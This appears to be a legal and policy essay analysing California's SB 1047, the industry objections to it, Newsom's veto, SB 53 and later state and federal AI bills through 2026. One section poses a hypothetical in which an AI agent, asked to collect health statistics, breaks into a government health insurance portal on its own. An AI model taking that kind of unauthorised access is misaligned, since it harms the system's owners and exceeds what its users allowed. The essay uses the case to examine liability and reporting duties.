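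*Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) would have given the firm a better argument. Businesses near a huge gas leak sued for the income they lost when residents moved away. They had no contract with the gas company over the leak, but the California Supreme Court still rejected their claims because they had suffered neither injury nor property damage. If an AI-assisted attack blacked out a city, a utility with burned-out transformers and the family of a patient who died could sue for negligence, but a shop that lost a week's sales probably could not. Much of the $500 million in damage from a cyberattack might be lost income like the shop's. SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages" without saying whether they included such losses, so it may have expanded liability to cover them.

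The victims would also have to deal with the fact that someone else carried out the attack, but American negligence law does not automatically excuse a careless party because a criminal intervened. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law, a third party's act does not prevent liability if the chance of that act is what makes the conduct negligent, even if the act is a crime. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), workers left a bulldozer unlocked, and young men who had been drinking started it and could not stop it. The California Supreme Court held that the bulldozer's owners had a duty to take reasonable care against this kind of misuse, so they had to answer for their own carelessness rather than for somebody else's wrong.

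That is the best reply to the objectors' third premise, but a victim could still lose. Courts sometimes refuse to recognize a duty of care even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman claimed that her husband had caught COVID-19 at work because his employer ignored safety rules, and had then infected her. The California Supreme Court ruled that the employer owed her no duty of care, mainly because such claims could place an enormous burden on businesses and courts. An AI developer could make a similar argument because a model might affect millions of people.

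Legislatures can also protect manufacturers. Congress did this for guns in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005), which bars most lawsuits against makers and sellers over criminal misuse of their products. Cities and victims had been suing under ordinary tort law, so the industry wanted a statute to stop the suits.

A victim would also have to prove that the attacker used a particular model and that it made a difference, which is hard because a developer has no logs from a copy running on someone else's computer. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make critical harms traceable to their models, as far as reasonably possible. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the research organization RAND, concludes that developers already face considerable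 exposure under existing law, especially if they neglect leading safety practices, but that it is uncertain how courts would apply that law.

Wiener was right that some victims could already sue, but the bill did go further than existing law, as Andreessen Horowitz argued. Punishing only the attacker would leave most victims of a catastrophe with little compensation. An attacker with $50,000 who causes $500 million in damage can pay for 0.01 percent of it, and one who works for a hostile government may never face a court.

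### When the model acts without being told to

The argument for punishing the person who misuses a model applies only when someone has misused it. SB 1047 also covered harm caused by models acting with limited human oversight, and in those cases the user may have asked for something innocent.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to collect health statistics, and the agent breaks into a government health insurance portal to get them. Nobody is hurt, and the direct damage is small.

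This breach would not have been a critical harm under SB 1047, even if the agent ran on a covered model, because it killed nobody and caused far less than $500 million in damage. The bill's requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours is more relevant. Such an incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user," but it also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The developer could have argued that a minor breach did not increase that risk, and the state could have replied that an agent that breaks into a government health system might do worse next time. Any report would have gone to California, even if the portal belonged to another country, and the bill did not require anyone to inform the affected government.

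The objectors' premises are weak in a case like this. The customer gave the agent an ordinary task, so there is little reason to punish the customer. If the developer had been running the agent itself, it would have been both developer and user. A company that operates a closed model can also restrict it or switch it off. The developer's best remaining defense is that it could not have foreseen the harm, but that defense would get weaker each time a similar incident became public.

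Users can still share the blame, for example if they give an agent broad access to sensitive systems and then ignore it. Under AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defenses, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

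If a model does something that nobody intended and that reasonable testing would not have revealed, a careful developer might owe nothing, and the victims would bear the loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for some AI harms, which would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. SB 1047 did not go that far, but the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

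## Did the matter belong to federal law?

OpenAI objected that California was the wrong government to impose SB 1047's requirements on developers, but it made few complaints about the requirements themselves. Andreessen Horowitz went further and argued that the bill was unconstitutional. Neither could rely on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because as of 2024 Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI that the bill could conflict with.

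### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21, 2024, two days after the main August amendments. He argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the new AI Safety Institute have the expertise to manage them (OpenAI, 2024). He said that if states hired from the same small pool of specialists, every agency would have fewer of them. Kwon also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and help China. He added that the treatment of open models depends partly on export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters.

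SB 1047 required developers to take care and let the state sue those that did not. Intelligence agencies know more than a state attorney general about who is trying to build a weapon, but the bill did not make California responsible for finding such people. States already legislate on the same dangers, and California has had its own criminal law against weapons of mass destruction since 1999.

Kwon also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, saying the federal government is the main regulator of both. The comparison is loose, since state commissions have regulated local telephone service for more than a century. He still left some issues to the states, including deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centers and power plants.

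PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that Wiener answered the same day that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill." This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed Board of Frontier Models only to object that state bodies would be in charge of them. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Wiener added that OpenAI had accepted the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable." That overstated OpenAI's position, because Kwon had supported only "the intent behind some of its provisions."

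Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but he doubted that it would. He said that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have had no protection while they waited for Congress.

The federal measures that OpenAI cited support his doubt. The company had endorsed three bills in Congress: one to authorize the AI Safety Institute, one to give researchers access to computing power, and one on AI education. None would have required a developer to prevent a catastrophe or pay for the damage. Kwon also relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. OpenAI had proposed more in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models.

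### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated. This principle is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 violated it because the bill's burdens were "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil."

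The firm relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. The grower already had a packing plant just over the California border and would have had to build a new one for about $200,000. The Supreme Court sided with the grower. Under the *Pike* test, if a law treats local and outside businesses alike and serves a legitimate local purpose, courts uphold it unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm's summary of the test left out the word "clearly," which makes a challenge sound easier than it is.

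The firm also cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the pork industry challenged a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. California raises very few pigs, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers in other states. As the firm pointed out, six justices kept the Pike test in some form, but California won the case. Four of the five justices in the majority found no substantial burden on interstate commerce. Three of the five thought judges could not weigh a cost in dollars against a moral interest in animal welfare. The whole court also rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business in other states.

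Like the pork law, SB 1047 treated Californian companies and others alike, and much of its cost would have fallen outside the state, since few developers would train a separate model for California. Its purpose carried more legal weight than the pork law's, because courts give states a lot of room to protect their residents' lives.

The firm's best point is that only local benefits count, and an AI-assisted attack could happen anywhere. About one in nine Americans lives in California, so if everyone in the country faced the same risk, Californians would get about a ninth of the protection. But even a ninth of the benefit of preventing a mass killing is substantial, and a judge would struggle to call the cost of audits and safety testing clearly excessive in comparison. The challenge would probably have failed, though it could have tied up the bill in court for years.

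Andreessen Horowitz's second constitutional objection was that the bill lacked any link to California. The firm wrote that a developer did not have to do business in the state or deal with Californians to be covered. Later in August, Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, PYMNTS reported.

He was describing how courts would apply the bill, and they could have required the missing connection to California themselves. A California court can hear a case against an outside company only if the company has enough contact with the state, and it presumes that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct elsewhere. A model sold to Californians would easily meet these conditions, much as pork sold in California did. The duties that applied before training are harder to defend. If a company trained a model in Texas and never offered it in California,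 the state would have had little basis for demanding a safety protocol.

The firm also claimed that developers could avoid the bill by moving out of state, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about interstate commerce. If moving ended a company's obligations, the bill placed little burden on companies in other states. If the bill instead applied to any company selling in California, a developer that moved would still have to comply in order to sell there.

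### Would companies have left?

OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz offered evidence: the state ranked ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, San Francisco and San Jose had recently lost technology jobs, and Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas. All of this happened before SB 1047 was introduced, and it shows more about costs in California than about AI law.

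Its better example came from Europe, where Apple and Meta had announced that they would withhold some AI models because of regulation. This makes it plausible that a company might also withhold a model from Californians, but it could do so without anyone having to move.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument. In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, but it had to be based on evidence and science.

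His main complaint was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to train them. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

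The point about smaller models was reasonable, but it supports covering more models and is a weak reason to exempt the largest ones. The point about basic functions applies less well to SB 1047. The same model can write a shopping list and help someone make a pathogen, and the bill's duties concerned the second ability.

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention liability, damages or lawsuits by the Attorney General. He came closest when he called for clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors", but he did not say whether careless developers counted as bad actors. The message therefore does not support the claim that he vetoed the bill because its liability standard was too harsh. He may have had reasons he did not write down, and he did worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public.

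### What California passed instead

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in an analysis of the September 5 text, the last version before passage.

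| | SB 1047, enrolled bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models or companies covered | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Definition of catastrophe | "Mass casualties" (no number given), $500 million in damage of specified kinds, or comparable harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident |
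| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Damages for harm | Yes, with no cap | None |

SB 53 settled one of the old complaints about vagueness by setting a casualty threshold. The choice of threshold was political. In July the bill set it at more than 100 people, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed cutting it to 50 in its analysis that month. The threshold mattered less than it would have in SB 1047, because it determined what a company had to write about and report rather than what it might have to pay for.

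After the legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, that the bill created no "new liability for harms caused by AI systems." A company can owe a penalty for breaking the promises in its safety framework, but it chooses those promises. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, while SB 1047 would have allowed up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model with $1 billion of training compute. Someone who sues a developer for negligence might also use the developer's published framework as evidence of what precautions it thought necessary.

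Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for judging models by size, but the new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a test based on company revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer could build a powerful and potentially risky model. Newsom still signed the bill, so his objection to size thresholds was probably not decisive by itself.

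### Who still objected

Several objectors to SB 1047 also opposed SB 53, which suggests that liability was not their only concern. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had both asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, opposed SB 53 "unless amended." The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes.

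TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce complained about trade secrets, the new whistleblower rules and a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error." They also asked the legislature to clarify that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. This was a version of their argument about downstream misuse, which they continued to make after the liability provisions were gone.

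Their milder position suggests that removing liability helped. How much it helped is unclear, because SB 53 also dropped the requirements for audits and a shutdown capability, and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator appear on neither of the committee's lists of opponents. That is weak evidence that they were satisfied, since companies often leave formal opposition to their trade associations. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined a comparable federal or European scheme. SB 53 met part of that request by letting the state accept federal rules at least as strict as its own. The law also applied the argument against a patchwork of rules to local governments, by barring California's cities and counties from regulating advanced models.

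Google continued to object to liability. In comments to the White House in March 2025, it argued that developers often have little knowledge of or control over how others use their models, and should not be responsible for misuse. In the same consultation, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigns for a single national framework for AI.

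### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one of the grounds for suing, the same argument Andreessen Horowitz had made against SB 1047. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court.

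New York enacted the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a law modeled on California's and New York's. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement.

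OpenAI had predicted a patchwork of state laws, and the three laws do differ. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. But the laws share a basic design of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. A company that meets the strictest version of each rule can probably satisfy all three states.

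Preemption came up again in Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models," as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This ban would have covered a law like SB 1047. It probably would not have stopped victims from suing for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI.

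A Senate draft in September came closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition sent senators a letter asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, which had both sponsored SB 1047.

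Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the floor. Wiener's 2024 prediction about Congress had held for two years.

### The bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three serious proposals on advanced AI now before Congress would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

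Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a requirement similar to the licensing Altman asked for in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

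The SAFE AI Act also deals most directly with liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. SB 1047, which the industry defeated in California, would have spared developers that took reasonable care. If the final text of the SAFE AI Act does not, it will be considerably tougher than SB 1047.

The proposal is also meant to leave states free to go further. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats behind it, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Companies could therefore face both federal liability and a patchwork of state laws.

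Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Those figures are very close to the ones in SB 53. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

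None of these proposals is law, so for now the binding rules on catastrophic AI risk come mainly from the states. Any bill Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will have to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
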